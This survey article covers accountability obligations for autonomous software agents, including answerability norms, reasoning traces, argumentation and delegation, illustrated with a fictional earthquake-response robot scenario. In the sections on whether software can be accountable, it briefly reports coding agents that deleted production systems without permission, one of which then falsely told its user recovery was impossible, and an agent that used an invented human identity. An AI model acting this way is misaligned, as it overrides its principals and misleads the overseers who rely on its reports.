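# Accountability obligations in argumentation-based agent reasoning

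## What it means for an autonomous agent to be accountable

Accountability is a relationship in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to another, who can question the explanation, judge it and impose consequences based on that judgment. The idea has a long history in politics and administration. Officials in ancient Athens had to defend their conduct before the public assembly ten times a year, and auditors checked the books of stewards who managed other people's estates. Research on multi-agent systems took up the idea much later. This branch of computer science studies autonomous agents, which are programs that pursue goals on their own while interacting with each other and with people. An accountable agent would have duties of its own, called accountability obligations, such as keeping records, answering questions about what it did, and accepting correction.

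Researchers define accountability in many ways. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review that found 113 distinct conceptions of it in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone. However, Schillemans (2013), in *The Public Accountability Review*, reviewed 210 papers from six disciplines and came to suspect that social scientists overstate the diversity of their concepts and overlook how far they agree.

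### The relation and its three phases

Computer scientists mostly borrow their definition of accountability from the study of European government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens described it as a social relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may ask questions and reach a judgment, and the actor may face consequences as a result. Researchers on multi-agent systems call the actor the account-giver and the forum the account-taker. The account-taker is often a superior who delegated a task, but courts and professional associations also call to account people who never worked for them.

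The account-giver's duty is limited to a domain, meaning the activities, practices or issues about which the account-taker may legitimately ask. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2020), in *Is Explanation the Real Key Factor for Innovation?*, add that an agent can be accountable for a process only if it controls that process and is aware of the situation it will have to account for. They use "control" broadly, to include the ability to get the necessary information from other agents.

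Cranefield and Oren divide the process into three phases, which they take from Schillemans. In the information phase, the account-giver reports what it did and with what result. In the debating phase, the account-taker examines the report, asks for more information and raises objections, while the account-giver answers and defends its course of action. In the judgment phase, the account-taker reaches a conclusion and decides what should follow. It may impose a sanction, have the error corrected, compensate those it harmed, or change rules and procedures to prevent a recurrence.

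Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the power to sanction. Some count reporting, justification and debate as enough. Bovens requires at least the possibility of a sanction, since otherwise the actor merely volunteers information. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, agrees, because an account-giver with nothing to fear can refuse to answer or ignore the verdict. Bovens nevertheless prefers the word "consequences", because a forum can also reward, and an ombudsman with no power to punish may be very effective in securing redress. "Consequences" also suits software better, since a changed rule or a withdrawn permission is a consequence but hardly a punishment. Kun adds a further step after the sanction, updating the system, because he takes the purpose of accountability to be better behaviour in future.

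### A delivery that arrives late

Cranefield and Oren illustrate the process with a fictional earthquake. Ground robots and aerial drones from several countries work under one human operator, who sets priorities and rules, can override the agents in critical situations, and calls them to account when something goes wrong. Some drones map the area, and the ground robots deliver supplies, clear debris or rescue casualties.

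Delivery robot S1 has to bring supplies to a zone where rescue robot C3 is looking after casualties. The routes are narrow, and S1 gets in C3's way. Rescue matters more than delivery, so S1 agrees to a detour that will add an hour. On the detour it meets an unmapped obstacle, and a debris-clearing robot has to change tasks to deal with it. This delays the delivery by several more hours, during which the condition of the wounded worsens significantly.

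S1 did not request a special mapping flight because a rule allows an agent to do so only for a mission with priority above 5, and only if its latest map is at least a day old. S1's mission had the required priority, but its map was two hours old. So no robot in the story malfunctioned or broke a rule, but the outcome was bad enough for the operator to question the robots and order changes.

### Responsibility, liability, transparency and explanation

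The late delivery helps to separate accountability from several concepts that people use in its place. One of these is responsibility, which has a forward-looking sense and a backward-looking one. *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2022) explains the forward-looking sense with a picnic for which Alice is responsible for the transport and Bob for the food. In that sense, S1 was responsible for the delivery from the start. Backward-looking responsibility concerns who brought an outcome about, which is much less clear here. S1 took the detour, C3 made it necessary, the mapping drones had not recorded the obstacle, and somebody chose one day as the threshold for a new map.

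Blame requires knowledge as well as causation. A child who kills her father while playing with a pistol causes his death, but may not be blameworthy if she could not know what a pistol does. S1 likewise did not know about the obstacle. For Yazdanpanah and colleagues, an agent is liable only if it violates a norm, a rule about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden under given conditions. S1 complied with its norm, so it is not liable in this sense.

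None of this releases S1 from its duty to answer. The account-taker needs the account to find out who caused what and who knew what, and it may act on what it learns even if nobody was at fault. In an example from Cranefield and Oren, a tribunal may clear a contractor who followed every safety regulation, but still order further precautions. Someone can also be responsible without being accountable. The political scientist Melvin Dubnick gives the example of a bus passenger who leaves the seat between two strangers empty, and the strangers then meet and later marry. The passenger is in a way responsible for the marriage, but nobody can demand that the passenger account for it.

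Yazdanpanah and colleagues treat accountability as the form of responsibility an agent bears for failing to deliver an allocated task, so by their definition S1 became accountable when it was late. Bovens uses the term more broadly. In his sense S1 was accountable throughout, and the operator could have asked it to account for a punctual delivery too. The broader usage is better for designing agents, because an agent that becomes answerable only after a failure has no reason to keep records beforehand.

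Transparency is the availability of information. If S1 published its route logs to everyone on the network, it would be transparent, but as Bovens points out, transparency does not by itself involve scrutiny by any particular forum. No one would yet have the right to question S1 and get an answer.

Explainability is closer to accountability, and Baldoni and colleagues complain that writers often confuse the two. They imagine a cash machine made up of two agents, one that deals with the customer and a parser that turns the typed amount into a number. A customer types "one hundred" in letters and the parser fails. When asked why, the parser can report only that it found a letter at the first position in the string. This explanation is correct but of little use, because the parser has no information about where the string came from or what it was for. The customer-facing agent has that information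 and could ask the customer to retype the amount, but only if the parser's report reaches it. Accountability provides that channel by settling in advance who may ask whom, and about what. Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos make the same distinction in *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents*. Answerability resembles explainability, but the agent must answer a specific party whose questions fall within an agreed scope.

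### The formal tools

That earlier paper also lists what an agent needs to act as the account-giver. The agent must recognise what others expect of it, including that it will give an account. It must keep enough information about its past reasoning to account for it later. It must be able to engage in an extended argument over its beliefs, plans and norms, and to change them when the argument warrants it. If its actions affect people, it must also take human values into account. No single formalism covers all these requirements, but existing ones cover some of them.

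Deontic logic deals with obligation and permission. Write O(a) for "a is obligatory", P(a) for "a is permitted" and F(a) for "a is forbidden". One operator is enough to define the others:

F(a) = O(¬a)  and  P(a) = ¬O(¬a)

An action is forbidden if refraining from it is obligatory, and permitted if refraining from it is not obligatory. An obligation can hold while the agent fails to meet it, which is what distinguishes an obligation from a prediction. Most norms are conditional. As an illustration, the mapping rule in the earthquake scenario could take this form:

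¬(priority > 5 ∧ map age ≥ 24 hours) → F(request mapping)

When the map is two hours old, the condition in brackets is false, so the prohibition applies to S1. The duty to answer is similarly conditional. A question triggers it, and the agent must then reply before a deadline. A well-known weakness of standard deontic logic is that it cannot consistently describe an agent with two conflicting duties, because one of its axioms rules out O(a) together with O(¬a).

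A logic of obligation does not describe how an agent decides. For that, the literature on accountable agents mostly uses BDI agents, programs that choose plans based on explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions. Such an agent updates its beliefs from what it observes and searches a library for plans that serve a current goal. It discards plans whose preconditions are false according to its beliefs and commits to one of the rest. That plan becomes an intention, which the agent carries out step by step unless the plan fails or no longer serves a purpose. Cranefield and Oren do not specify how their robots work internally, but S1 could, for example, be a BDI agent with three plans: drive the direct route, take the detour, or request a mapping flight and then decide. The first plan requires a free route and the third requires permission. S1 believes that neither condition is met, so it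 forms the intention to take the detour. A log of executed actions would show only the detour. To learn why S1 never requested the flight, the operator needs the trace, a record that also contains the options S1 rejected and the plans that failed.

An argument is a conclusion together with the premises and rules that support it. One argument attacks another if it gives a reason to reject it, for instance by denying a premise. Phan Minh Dung showed in 1995 that much can be worked out from the attacks alone. His theory starts from a set of arguments and the attacks between them, and identifies extensions, which are sets of arguments that an agent can accept together under a stated criterion. The most cautious of the usual criteria yields the grounded extension. A set S defends an argument if each of the argument's attackers is attacked by a member of S, and Def(S) is the set of all arguments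 that S defends. The grounded extension is found by starting with the empty set and applying Def repeatedly until nothing changes.

Here is an illustration with three arguments about S1's choice of route:

- A: S1 should take the direct route, because it is the fastest.
- B: S1 should keep off the direct route, because it would block C3's rescue there.
- C: C3 has finished and left the route, according to its latest position report.

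Argument C is an addition to the scenario, in which C3 stays where it is. Because rescue takes precedence over delivery, B attacks A and A does not attack B in return. C attacks B. The computation then goes as follows:

1. Def(∅) = {C}, because C is the only argument without an attacker.
2. Def({C}) = {A, C}, because B is the only attacker of A, and C attacks B.
3. Def({A, C}) = {A, C}, so the procedure stops.

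The grounded extension is {A, C}, so S1 may take the direct route. Without C, as in the original story, the grounded extension is {B} and S1 has to give way. That second result depends on rescue taking precedence. If A and B attacked each other and there were no C, neither would get in at the first step, and the grounded extension would be empty. A less cautious criterion, preferred extensions, would then give {A} and {B} as two acceptable positions, and the agent would have to choose between them. No criterion of this kind can establish whether C3 has really left, because the theory takes the arguments as given.

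In an inquiry, the parties take turns presenting arguments, and a dialogue protocol specifies which moves each speaker may make, when, and with what effect. Many protocols use a commitment store, described by the philosopher Charles Hamblin in 1970, which is a public list of the statements a speaker has made and may have to defend. If S1 asserts that C3 is on the direct route, the assertion enters S1's store. If the operator then asks "why?", under a typical protocol S1 must either give a reason, which also enters the store, or withdraw the assertion.

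An agent's commitment is publicly recorded, but it need not match what the agent believes or what happened. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes how a coding agent on the platform Replit wiped a production database in 2025 against explicit instructions. The agent then told its user that a rollback would not work, and the user recovered the data by hand. A protocol could have made the agent defend that statement, but someone would still have had to check it against a record or the database itself to show that it was false.

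### Can software be accountable at all?

One can accept all these tools and still deny that they make anything accountable. On this view, accountability requires a moral agent that can answer for its conduct, and software is not one. It cannot go to prison or feel remorse, so sanctioning it is pointless. Medsker and Virmani trace the confusion to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that operates without a prompt at every step, while Kant used it for a rational being's capacity to give itself moral law. Blaming a failure on a system's autonomy confuses the two senses and draws attention away from the people who set the system's objectives and permissions.

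Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, develop the objection into a claim that some arrangements make accountability impossible. They regard being accountable as a status, like being a company director, that institutions confer on those they expect to be able to justify their conduct, submit to judgment and face consequences. In their view, if no available actor meets that expectation, no one can be accountable, and auditing will not help while the arrangement lasts. They analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, derived 20 conditions that make accountability unachievable, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source agent system. In one OpenClaw incident, the only actor anyone could identify was the agent, which used an invented human identity.

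The interviews show how professionals think about AI accountability, but they cannot establish that such accountability is impossible. That conclusion rests on the conceptual argument, which is also limited because it concerns whole arrangements of people, systems and institutions. Nguyen and colleagues allow that changing the arrangement may make accountability possible.

Cranefield and Oren could accept nearly all of this. They set aside the accountability of the people who develop and deploy AI, and ask what an agent would have to do to take part in an accountability relation. The obligations they describe serve control, learning and explanation, none of which requires a moral agent. They serve control because an agent that may have to answer for a goal has reason to prioritise it, learning because an inquiry can lead to better plans or norms for the agents involved, and explanation because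 the duty to answer forces opaque programs to produce reasons. Bovens wrote that an actor must *feel* obliged to come forward. In software, a represented obligation that influences the agent's choices has to take the place of that feeling. Yazdanpanah and colleagues treat sanctions similarly. The agent counts the expected sanction as a penalty when it decides how to act, and they explicitly do not propose to treat an artefact as liable.

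Moral and legal responsibility would then stay with people, as at least one tribunal has ruled. In a 2024 Canadian case described by Medsker and Virmani, Air Canada argued that its chatbot, which had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected the argument and awarded the passenger C$812.

This reply refutes the claim that accountability obligations for software are meaningless, but it does not show that they achieve their purposes. Sanctions can control an agent only if it takes them into account when choosing actions, and even then they may have side effects. People who expect to be held to account take fewer risks. Cranefield and Oren think that rational agents designed to reason about accountability should not show this tendency, because it seems to stem from human psychology. Yazdanpanah and colleagues predict that such agents will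 prefer less risky conduct, and they welcome this. Their prediction seems more plausible, because an agent that subtracts expected sanctions from the value of each action will avoid risk even without human bias, unless it may also be held to account for doing too little.

The evidence on learning is also thinner than one might expect. Bovens named learning as one of three benefits that recur throughout the literature on public accountability, and Cranefield and Oren rely on him. But when Schillemans counted the papers on the subject, he found very few, some by him and his colleagues, and conceded that their earlier claim about its prominence was inaccurate. He still considers learning a valid perspective. For software agents, Cranefield and Oren offer the fictional earthquake and propose building a simulated one as a testbed.

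*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a set of case studies, finds that agents do not reliably behave as if they were accountable to their owners. It leaves open whether the owner, the user who triggered an action or the deploying organisation should be responsible for it.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats an agent for which no human owner can be found as the hardest case. Even when the people involved are known, the wrong one can be held responsible. According to Medsker and Virmani, Amazon's coding agent Kiro set out to fix a defect in December 2025, deleted and rebuilt a production environment without asking anyone, and caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. A complete trace of Kiro's reasoning would have shown why it chose to delete the environment, but neither the trace nor the agent's own obligations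 would settle whether the engineer, the tool's designers or the company should answer for that choice.

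## Writing the duty to answer as an obligation

Before a program can act on a duty to answer, its designers have to state exactly when the duty arises and what discharges it. Cranefield and colleagues proposed a formula for this in 2019. They model answerability as a conditional norm, which they write as

answerable(ag, at, QL, S, δt, rt)

The condition of the norm, which applies to every question q, is

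PREV(ask(at, ag, q)) ∧ in_scope(q, QL, S)

and when this condition is true, the norm creates the obligation

O(valid_reply(ag, at, q, S, δt) < now + rt)

In words, whenever *at* has just asked *ag* a question q that belongs to the agreed language and scope, *ag* must send a valid reply before the time rt runs out. The parameters have these meanings:

- *ag* is the account-giver and *at* is the account-taker.
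- QL is the query language, in which *at* must put its questions.
- S is the scope. Not every question that QL can express is relevant to the relationship, so S might admit only questions about certain kinds of goal, or about what *ag* did in a certain role.
- δt is how far back a question may reach. It also limits how long *ag* must keep records, and it can be infinite.
- rt is the longest time *ag* may take to reply.

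PREV(a) means that action a led to the current state, and O(a < t) is the obligation to do a before time t. The variable *now* is the time when the conditions became true. If it moved with the clock, the deadline would always be rt away and the agent could never miss it.

The parties may agree on the language and scope, or someone may impose them. Cranefield and colleagues leave "valid reply" abstract within the obligation and assume that both parties know what counts as one, though they also suggest a test. They propose the formula using notation from an existing logic of obligations with deadlines, and report neither a proof about it nor an implementation. Cranefield and Oren later called the analysis "semi-formal" and left it out of their own paper.

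### Four questions for S1

Suppose a delivery robot, S1, owes its operator answers under answerable(S1, operator, QL, S, 48 hours, 15 minutes). QL contains questions of the forms "why did you do X?" and "why did you not do X?", which Michael Winikoff has studied as a way of debugging BDI agents. The scope S covers S1's supply deliveries for this operator. It is 14:00 on Wednesday, and S1 has just made a late delivery.

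The operator asks why S1 did not request a mapping flight that morning. The question has a permitted form and concerns a delivery, so S1 must reply before 14:15. If S1 reports at 14:04 that its map was two hours old and that the rule requires the map to be a day old before it requests a flight, it has met its obligation. A follow-up question would create another obligation with its own 15-minute deadline.

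The operator then asks why S1 carried a generator to a field hospital on Tuesday. S1 did that job for another organisation, so the question is outside the scope and creates no obligation. But the formula does not stop the operator from asking or S1 from answering. Cranefield and Oren point out that privacy may be an issue when an agent works for several parties at once. Protecting the hospital's information would require a separate prohibition on S1 disclosing it.

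A third question concerns a delivery on the previous Sunday, more than 48 hours ago. It still triggers the duty, because δt appears only inside valid_reply and not in the condition. S1 would violate the duty by staying silent, but can discharge it by replying that it has no answer, which Cranefield and colleagues count as valid if the trace for the permitted period contains none.

Cranefield and colleagues write the period as [t − δt, t] but do not specify whether t is the time of the question or of the reply. If it is the time of the reply, S1 could receive a question about a decision made 47 hours and 50 minutes earlier, wait 11 minutes, and correctly report that the permitted period contains no answer. Designers can prevent this by fixing t at the time of the question.

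Suppose the operator asks at 14:30 why S1 chose the detour, and S1 sends a complete and correct answer at 14:50. S1 has still violated its obligation, because the deadline was 14:45. The formula attaches no consequence to the violation and includes no duty to answer after the deadline. The operator can only ask again, which gives S1 another 15 minutes. To deal with an agent that keeps missing deadlines, someone would have to add a second norm, such as one that bars S1 from new missions until it answers.

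### A permission to ask

In *Accountability, Responsibility and Robustness in Agent Organizations*, Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio write A(x, y, r, u) to mean that x, the account-giver, is accountable to y, the account-taker, for u in the context r. Once r holds, x has an obligation to give an account of u if y asks, and y also has permission to ask. The relation does not oblige x to achieve u.

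Both r and u describe events and the order in which they should occur. For example, a · b means that a must come before b. After each event, a procedure called residuation computes what is left of an expression. If the remainder is ⊤ (true), the events have satisfied the expression, and if it is 0, they no longer can. Here is an illustration with r = assign and u = load · deliver · deadline, where "deadline" is the moment the agreed delivery time arrives:

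1. The operator assigns the mission. The remainder of r is ⊤, so the operator may ask for an account from now on.
2. S1 loads the supplies. The remainder of u is deliver · deadline.
3. The deadline arrives before S1 delivers. The remainder of u is 0, because the delivery should have come first.

If the operator now asks what happened, S1 must disclose the event that made u unachievable. That event is the passing of the deadline, which the operator already knows about. The account would mention the unmapped obstacle only if the designer had included such obstacles among the events relevant to u.

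The two approaches differ mainly in what an account contains. *Accountability in multi-agent organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2022) defines an account as a sequence of events relevant to the task. Cranefield and colleagues base the reply on the trace, so only their kind of account would explain why S1 never requested a mapping flight, unless the designer explicitly asks for such reasons. The 2022 paper lets the designer do this through account templates, which specify what an account must contain.

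The relation also has no counterpart to rt. In the 2022 version, it starts inactive, becomes ready when r occurs, and becomes engaged when y asks. Once x has given the account, the relation returns to ready, and y may ask again. A deadline for leaving the engaged state would have to come from elsewhere in the organisation's norms. However, Baldoni and colleagues implemented their version by extending JaCaMo, a platform for programming organisations of agents. In the extension, asking for an account and giving one are goals that agents can pursue, and rules link these goals to the agents' other goals.

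The two groups also differ on whether an agent must consent. Cranefield and colleagues allow someone to impose the scope. In *The AThOS Project*, Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio hold that an agent is accountable only for goals it has explicitly accepted, and that it must be able to state what it needs to achieve them. In their example, a worker prepares a wall with leftover dark filler, so the painter cannot paint it white at the agreed price. If nobody stated any requirements, it is hard to say who should answer for this. If the painter had asked for a white wall before accepting the job, the organisation would have made that a condition of the first worker's task, and the first worker would be accountable.

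Requiring consent protects an agent from duties it could not have known about, but lets it avoid accountability by refusing. It does not protect an agent that accepts carelessly. If an agent declares that it can achieve an impossible goal under certain conditions, and the organisation provides those conditions, Baldoni and colleagues hold the agent accountable for the failure.

### Commitments and the standing to complain

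Multi-agent researchers already used social commitments to represent what one agent owes another. In a social commitment, a debtor promises a creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent becomes true. For example, S1 might commit to the operator to deliver the supplies if the operator assigns it the mission. Once the operator assigns the mission, the commitment amounts to an obligation to deliver.

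Baldoni and colleagues object that this is not enough for accountability. If the debtor breaks the commitment, the creditor has a right to complain but cannot make the debtor explain. Without an explanation, the creditor may be unable to find out what happened or to recover from it.

Chopra and Singh, in *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, build accountability out of commitments and other norms. They start from expectations, such as a group may have that the last person out of a room will switch off the lights. When the organisation recognises this expectation as legitimate, it becomes an accountability requirement, and the last person out is accountable for the lights. If a hospital leaks a patient's records, the patient has standing to demand an explanation and possibly a remedy.

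They distinguish four kinds of requirement. The party that makes a commitment is accountable for it, whether the commitment is a promise to do something or an assurance that something is true. The party subject to a prohibition is accountable for not doing what it forbids. The party that grants an authorisation is accountable for ensuring that the other party can use it. The fourth kind is a power, the ability to change what the parties owe each other, for instance by cancelling an order. The party that grants a power must likewise ensure that it works.

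Chopra and Singh apply this scheme to an existing study of patient transfers in a 501-bed hospital. Departments often failed to report free beds, sometimes because nurses near the end of a shift wanted to avoid an hour of cumbersome work. The emergency department's charge nurse also had to wait until a colleague in neurosciences was ready to hear a report on each patient. Chopra and Singh propose a commitment by neurosciences to report a bed as soon as it becomes free, and an authorisation for the emergency department to upload its reports. If the upload does not work, the emergency department can complain about neurosciences. They did not try these changes in the hospital, and they concede that stating the requirements would not guarantee that anyone meets them.

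Sanctions are separate in this scheme. Chopra and Singh point out that a nurse who saves a life by giving a drug without authorisation might even deserve a reward. If the hospital wants to demote charge nurses who fail to report free beds, it can commit to doing so in a second requirement.

Baldoni and colleagues are right that an ordinary commitment contains no duty to explain. In Chopra and Singh's approach, that duty comes from the standing they attach to every requirement, but they do not specify what the explanation must contain or when it is due. The duty is easy to add, because it can itself be a commitment, with the question as its antecedent and the reply as its consequent. Cranefield and colleagues mention this as an alternative to their own norm. S1 would then have two commitments and could break either while keeping the other, for example by delivering late and explaining why,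 or by delivering on time and refusing to answer questions.

### Passing a task on

Agents often delegate their tasks. Suppose S1 gets the debris-clearing robot D8 to remove the obstacle. The operator then needs to know which agent remains responsible for removing it, and whether S1 can explain work it did not do.

Norman and Reed (2009), in *A Logic of Delegation*, deal with responsibility. They write SₓA for "x is responsible for achieving the state A", where S has nothing to do with the scope above. Delegation appears as one responsibility inside another, and two principles govern it:

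SₓSᵧA → SᵧA  and  SₓSᵧA → SₓA

If S1 is responsible for D8 being responsible for a clear road, then D8 is responsible for the clear road by the first principle, and S1 is also responsible for it by the second. The second principle follows an old legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts in person. S1 can therefore share its responsibility with D8 but cannot get rid of it by delegating.

The logic is less helpful when the task fails, because another of its axioms, SₓA → A, limits it to successful action. If D8 never clears the road, no one was responsible, in this sense, for a clear road. A designer would have to describe the failure as a separate state, such as "the road is still blocked", and work out who was responsible for that.

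Time raises a further problem, which Norman and Reed discuss with an uncomfortable example. A consultant releases a psychiatric patient, who goes home and murders his family. Writing F for "at some point in a possible future", they compare two conclusions:

SₓFA  and  FSₓA

The first makes the consultant responsible for the possibility of the murder, which might support a charge of negligence. The second may make the consultant responsible for the murder itself. Norman and Reed think many social systems should not adopt the axiom that yields the second conclusion. A designer could similarly limit the scope of the answerability formula, so that S1 must answer for its decision to use D8 but not for everything D8 does afterwards.

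The order "All of you stand up!" addresses each member of a group, while "Someone shut the door!" requires only that at least one person act. If the door stays open, it is unclear whom to question first.

None of this gives S1 the information it needs to answer. Its own trace may show only that it asked D8 for help. Baldoni and colleagues offer a solution in their 2022 paper and illustrate it with a bakery owned by Harold. A customer who has placed an order may ask Harold about any step in making the bread, but his employees do the work. Mike kneads the dough, Bart prepares the oven and bakes, and Sheila sells the bread. If the customer asks about the baking, Harold can give a reliable account only if Bart is accountable to him for it. These accountability agreements form a feedback chain from Bart through Harold to the customer.

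Baldoni and colleagues prove that such a chain exists for every part of a process if each elementary task has an agent responsible for it and the agreements form a tree that ends in those responsibilities. This is why they argue that accountability requires an account-giver who is able to give a sound account, as well as a right to ask and a duty to answer. However, the proof concerns the organisation's design. Agents can still ignore an obligation and risk a sanction, so a chain does not guarantee that Bart will report.

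The approaches compare as follows:

| Approach | Who owes what | Trigger | Deadline | What violation brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability formula | The account-giver owes a valid reply | A question in the agreed language and scope | rt after the question | Nothing, unless another norm adds a consequence |
| A(x, y, r, u) | x owes y an account of u, but not u itself | r holds and y asks | None in the relation | Nothing in the relation; the organisation's norms may add a sanction |
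| Social commitment | The debtor owes the creditor the consequent | The antecedent becomes true | Only if the consequent includes one | The creditor may complain |
| Accountability requirement | The account-giver owes what the norm leads the account-taker to expect | The antecedent becomes true | Only if the consequent includes one | The account-taker may demand an explanation and complain to the organisation, which may impose a sanction |
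| Logic of delegation | Delegator and delegate are both responsible for the result; neither owes an answer | One agent is responsible for another's responsibility | None | Not covered |

### Are norms enough?

Chopra and Singh (2014), in *The Thing Itself Speaks*, had already proposed accountability requirements as a foundation for systems in which people and organisations interact through technology. Cranefield and Oren agree that norms and commitments matter for accountability, but they argue that these do not capture all of its elements, and that an accountable agent therefore needs more than techniques for reasoning about them.

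The formulas above support the abilities to keep records, explain and argue that Cranefield and colleagues require. A norm can require S1 to send a valid reply by 14:15, but it does not give S1 these abilities. Baldoni and colleagues make the related point that an account-giver in an organisation may depend on what others report. They regard Cranefield and colleagues' work as complementary to their own, but note that it lacks a view of the organisation as a whole and does not deal with exceptions.

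Chopra and Singh can accept most of this. In reply to the 2019 paper, they agreed that explaining, arguing and adapting are useful capabilities for agents that respond to accountability requirements. They aim to specify what the parties owe each other, and deliberately leave aside how individual agents work. Norms may well be enough for that purpose. Cranefield and Oren do not show that any part of accountability is impossible to state as a norm, and they list answerability, responsiveness and logging as things norms could cover. They exclude transparency, which they consider too abstract and would rather treat as a design goal.

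A deeper difference is who can be accountable. Chopra and Singh's parties are people and organisations, and they look for an accountable one behind whatever software seems to do. In the hospital, the IT operator is accountable for making the records software notify departments of transfers. In the earthquake, the organisation that supplied S1 would presumably be accountable for the late delivery. Cranefield and Oren want S1 itself to be a party to the accountability relation, so S1's abilities matter more to them.

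### Duties that the formulas omit

The answerability formula and A(x, y, r, u) create an obligation only after someone asks. An accountable agent also has duties before and after that point.

Logging is one of them. The parameter δt implies that S1 needs records of the last 48 hours, but the formula contains no obligation to make them. An agent that records nothing violates no norm until someone asks a question it cannot answer, and by then it is too late to start. The missing duty is easy to write in the same notation. One possible version, constructed here as an illustration, is:

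PREV(decide(S1, d)) ∧ relevant(d, S) → O(record(S1, d) < now + 1 minute)

A second norm would forbid S1 from deleting the record within 48 hours. Cranefield and colleagues recount an example from Chopra and Singh's 2014 paper that combines the two duties, in which a food company must retain tracking information and give it to a regulator on demand. The predicate "relevant" is the hard part to define. Cranefield and Oren note that the two parties may disagree about what is relevant, and that events outside the agent's control may change what is relevant.

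Responsiveness is the duty to attend to the needs of the people an agent serves without waiting for a question or an order. Cranefield and Oren's example is a robot that looks after an office kitchen and should clean more often when a big project deadline approaches. This duty is harder to write as a conditional obligation, because no single event triggers it and no single action fulfils it. A designer could require the robot to keep the kitchen clean at all times, but the robot would still have to predict when that will take more work, and perhaps ask a second robot to help.

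The agent must also accept correction. After questioning S1, the operator in the earthquake scenario changes the threshold so that a map counts as out of date after one hour instead of one day. Chopra and Singh's scheme can represent the operator's authority to do this as a power. Using this power changes S1's norm at once, but S1's behaviour changes only if its program can replace the old threshold everywhere it uses it to choose plans.

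A duty to accept every correction would be too strong, though. The same operator tells the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so that they can fly more often, and a few days later several stop working. A further inquiry finds that the operator never consulted a maintenance technician, and a new norm requires operators to do so. The drones had no duty to object to the order, and neither formula provides a way to object.

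## What an agent must record and what counts as a valid answer

Cranefield and colleagues suggest checking whether a reply is valid by comparing it with the agent's trace, so the contents of the trace matter a great deal.

### What goes into the trace

Cranefield and Oren propose a full trace that covers the whole period the account-taker may ask about, including successful plans, rejected options and failures. It also records the relevant state of the world at each decision point, the justification for each choice and the results the agent observed. It leaves out what stays the same from task to task, such as the planning method and the plan library, though an account may still include a particular plan.

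As an illustration, S1's trace for the morning of the late delivery might contain these entries:

- 09:00, state: mission priority 7, map 2 hours old, C3 on the direct route.
- 09:00, rejected: direct route. Failed condition: route is free.
- 09:00, rejected: request a mapping flight. Failed condition: map is at least 24 hours old.
- 09:00, selected: detour.
- 09:40, action failed: drive the next stretch. Observation: obstacle not on the map.

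The two rejections are included because people ask about things that did not happen. According to *NuzzleBug* (2023), a paper on debugging Scratch programs, Ko and Myers observed that programmers naturally ask "why did ...?" about unexpected output and "why didn't ...?" about missing output. Whyline-style debuggers answer both kinds of question by combining a record of the execution with an analysis of the code, which is needed because the record has no entries for steps that did not run. A BDI agent can avoid part of this problem by recording every condition it tests, including those that turn out false. For an agent built on a language model, the comparable record is the trajectory of observations, reasoning steps and tool calls described in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026).

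Observed results are harder to record than decisions. Winikoff's method for debugging BDI agents, which Cranefield and colleagues take as a starting point, assumes that each new belief can be linked to the action that produced it. In practice, an action may succeed only partly, and its effects may appear much later. The agent may then be able to give only the most likely cause based on the trace.

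### Two conditions for a valid reply

Write T for the part of the trace that falls within the permitted period and is relevant to the question q and the scope S. Cranefield and colleagues treat T as a set of facts and q as a formula with variables. An answer σ gives the variables values. If the operator asks "for what reason x did you reject the mapping flight?", σ might set x to "the map was less than a day old". The notation T ⊨ σ(q) means that T entails the completed formula. A reply is valid if it meets one of two conditions:

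- **No answer.** S1 replies ⊥, and there is no σ for which T ⊨ σ(q).
- **Answer with reasons.** S1 replies with σ and a set of reasons, and T ⊨ σ(q). T consists of the reasons and the remaining facts, called *rest*, and rest ⊭ σ(q).

S1 may not reply "no answer" when the trace T contains an answer. T reflects the reasoning S1 actually went through, whether or not S1 stored it, so S1 cannot make "no answer" valid by deleting its records. If S1 gives an answer, T must entail it, and S1 must cite facts without which T would no longer entail it.

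A valid reply can still be false or selective. If S1 wrongly believed that C3 was on the direct route, the trace contains that belief, and S1 can validly cite it. If the operator asks which options S1 rejected, each rejected option is a separate σ, and a reply that names only one of them is valid.

The requirement on reasons is also weaker than it looks, as a constructed example shows. On a different mission, the operator asks whether S1 was permitted to request a mapping flight. The trace contains two facts:

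- a: the mission has priority 7.
- b: the latest map is 30 hours old.

Together these facts meet both conditions of S1's rule for such flights, so the answer is yes. If S1 replies "yes, because the mission has priority 7", the reply is valid, because b does not entail the answer without a. But a high priority alone does not permit a flight, so S1 has given only half of the justification.

Suppose the trace also contains a fact c, that the operator has specifically authorised a flight for this mission, which is enough without a or b. Citing a alone now fails, because c remains in the trace and entails the answer. Citing a and b together fails for the same reason, although they fully justify the answer. Citing c alone fails because a and b remain. Citing a and c passes, because b does not support the answer on its own.

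A set of facts is a minimal support if it entails the answer and none of its proper subsets does. Here the minimal supports are {a, b} and {c}. If removing facts never creates new support, a reply passes exactly when it cites at least one fact from every minimal support. The whole trace always does this, unless the answer would follow without any facts. The condition therefore allows S1 to give only a fragment of a reason or to send the operator the whole trace.

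Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not fully specify which reasons an agent should give, and expect follow-up questions to bring out the rest. Cranefield and Oren consider it highly unlikely that a human account-taker could analyse an entire trace.

### Sufficient, necessary and minimal reasons

Borg and Bex (2024), in *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, ask which arguments explain why an argument A is acceptable. They consider only relevant arguments, meaning those that directly or indirectly attack or defend A and do not attack themselves. For an accepted argument A, they define three properties:

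- A set of relevant arguments is *sufficient* if none of its members attacks another and the set defends both itself and A against every attacker.
- A relevant argument B is *necessary* if every admissible set that contains A also contains B. A set is admissible if none of its members attacks another and it defends all of them.
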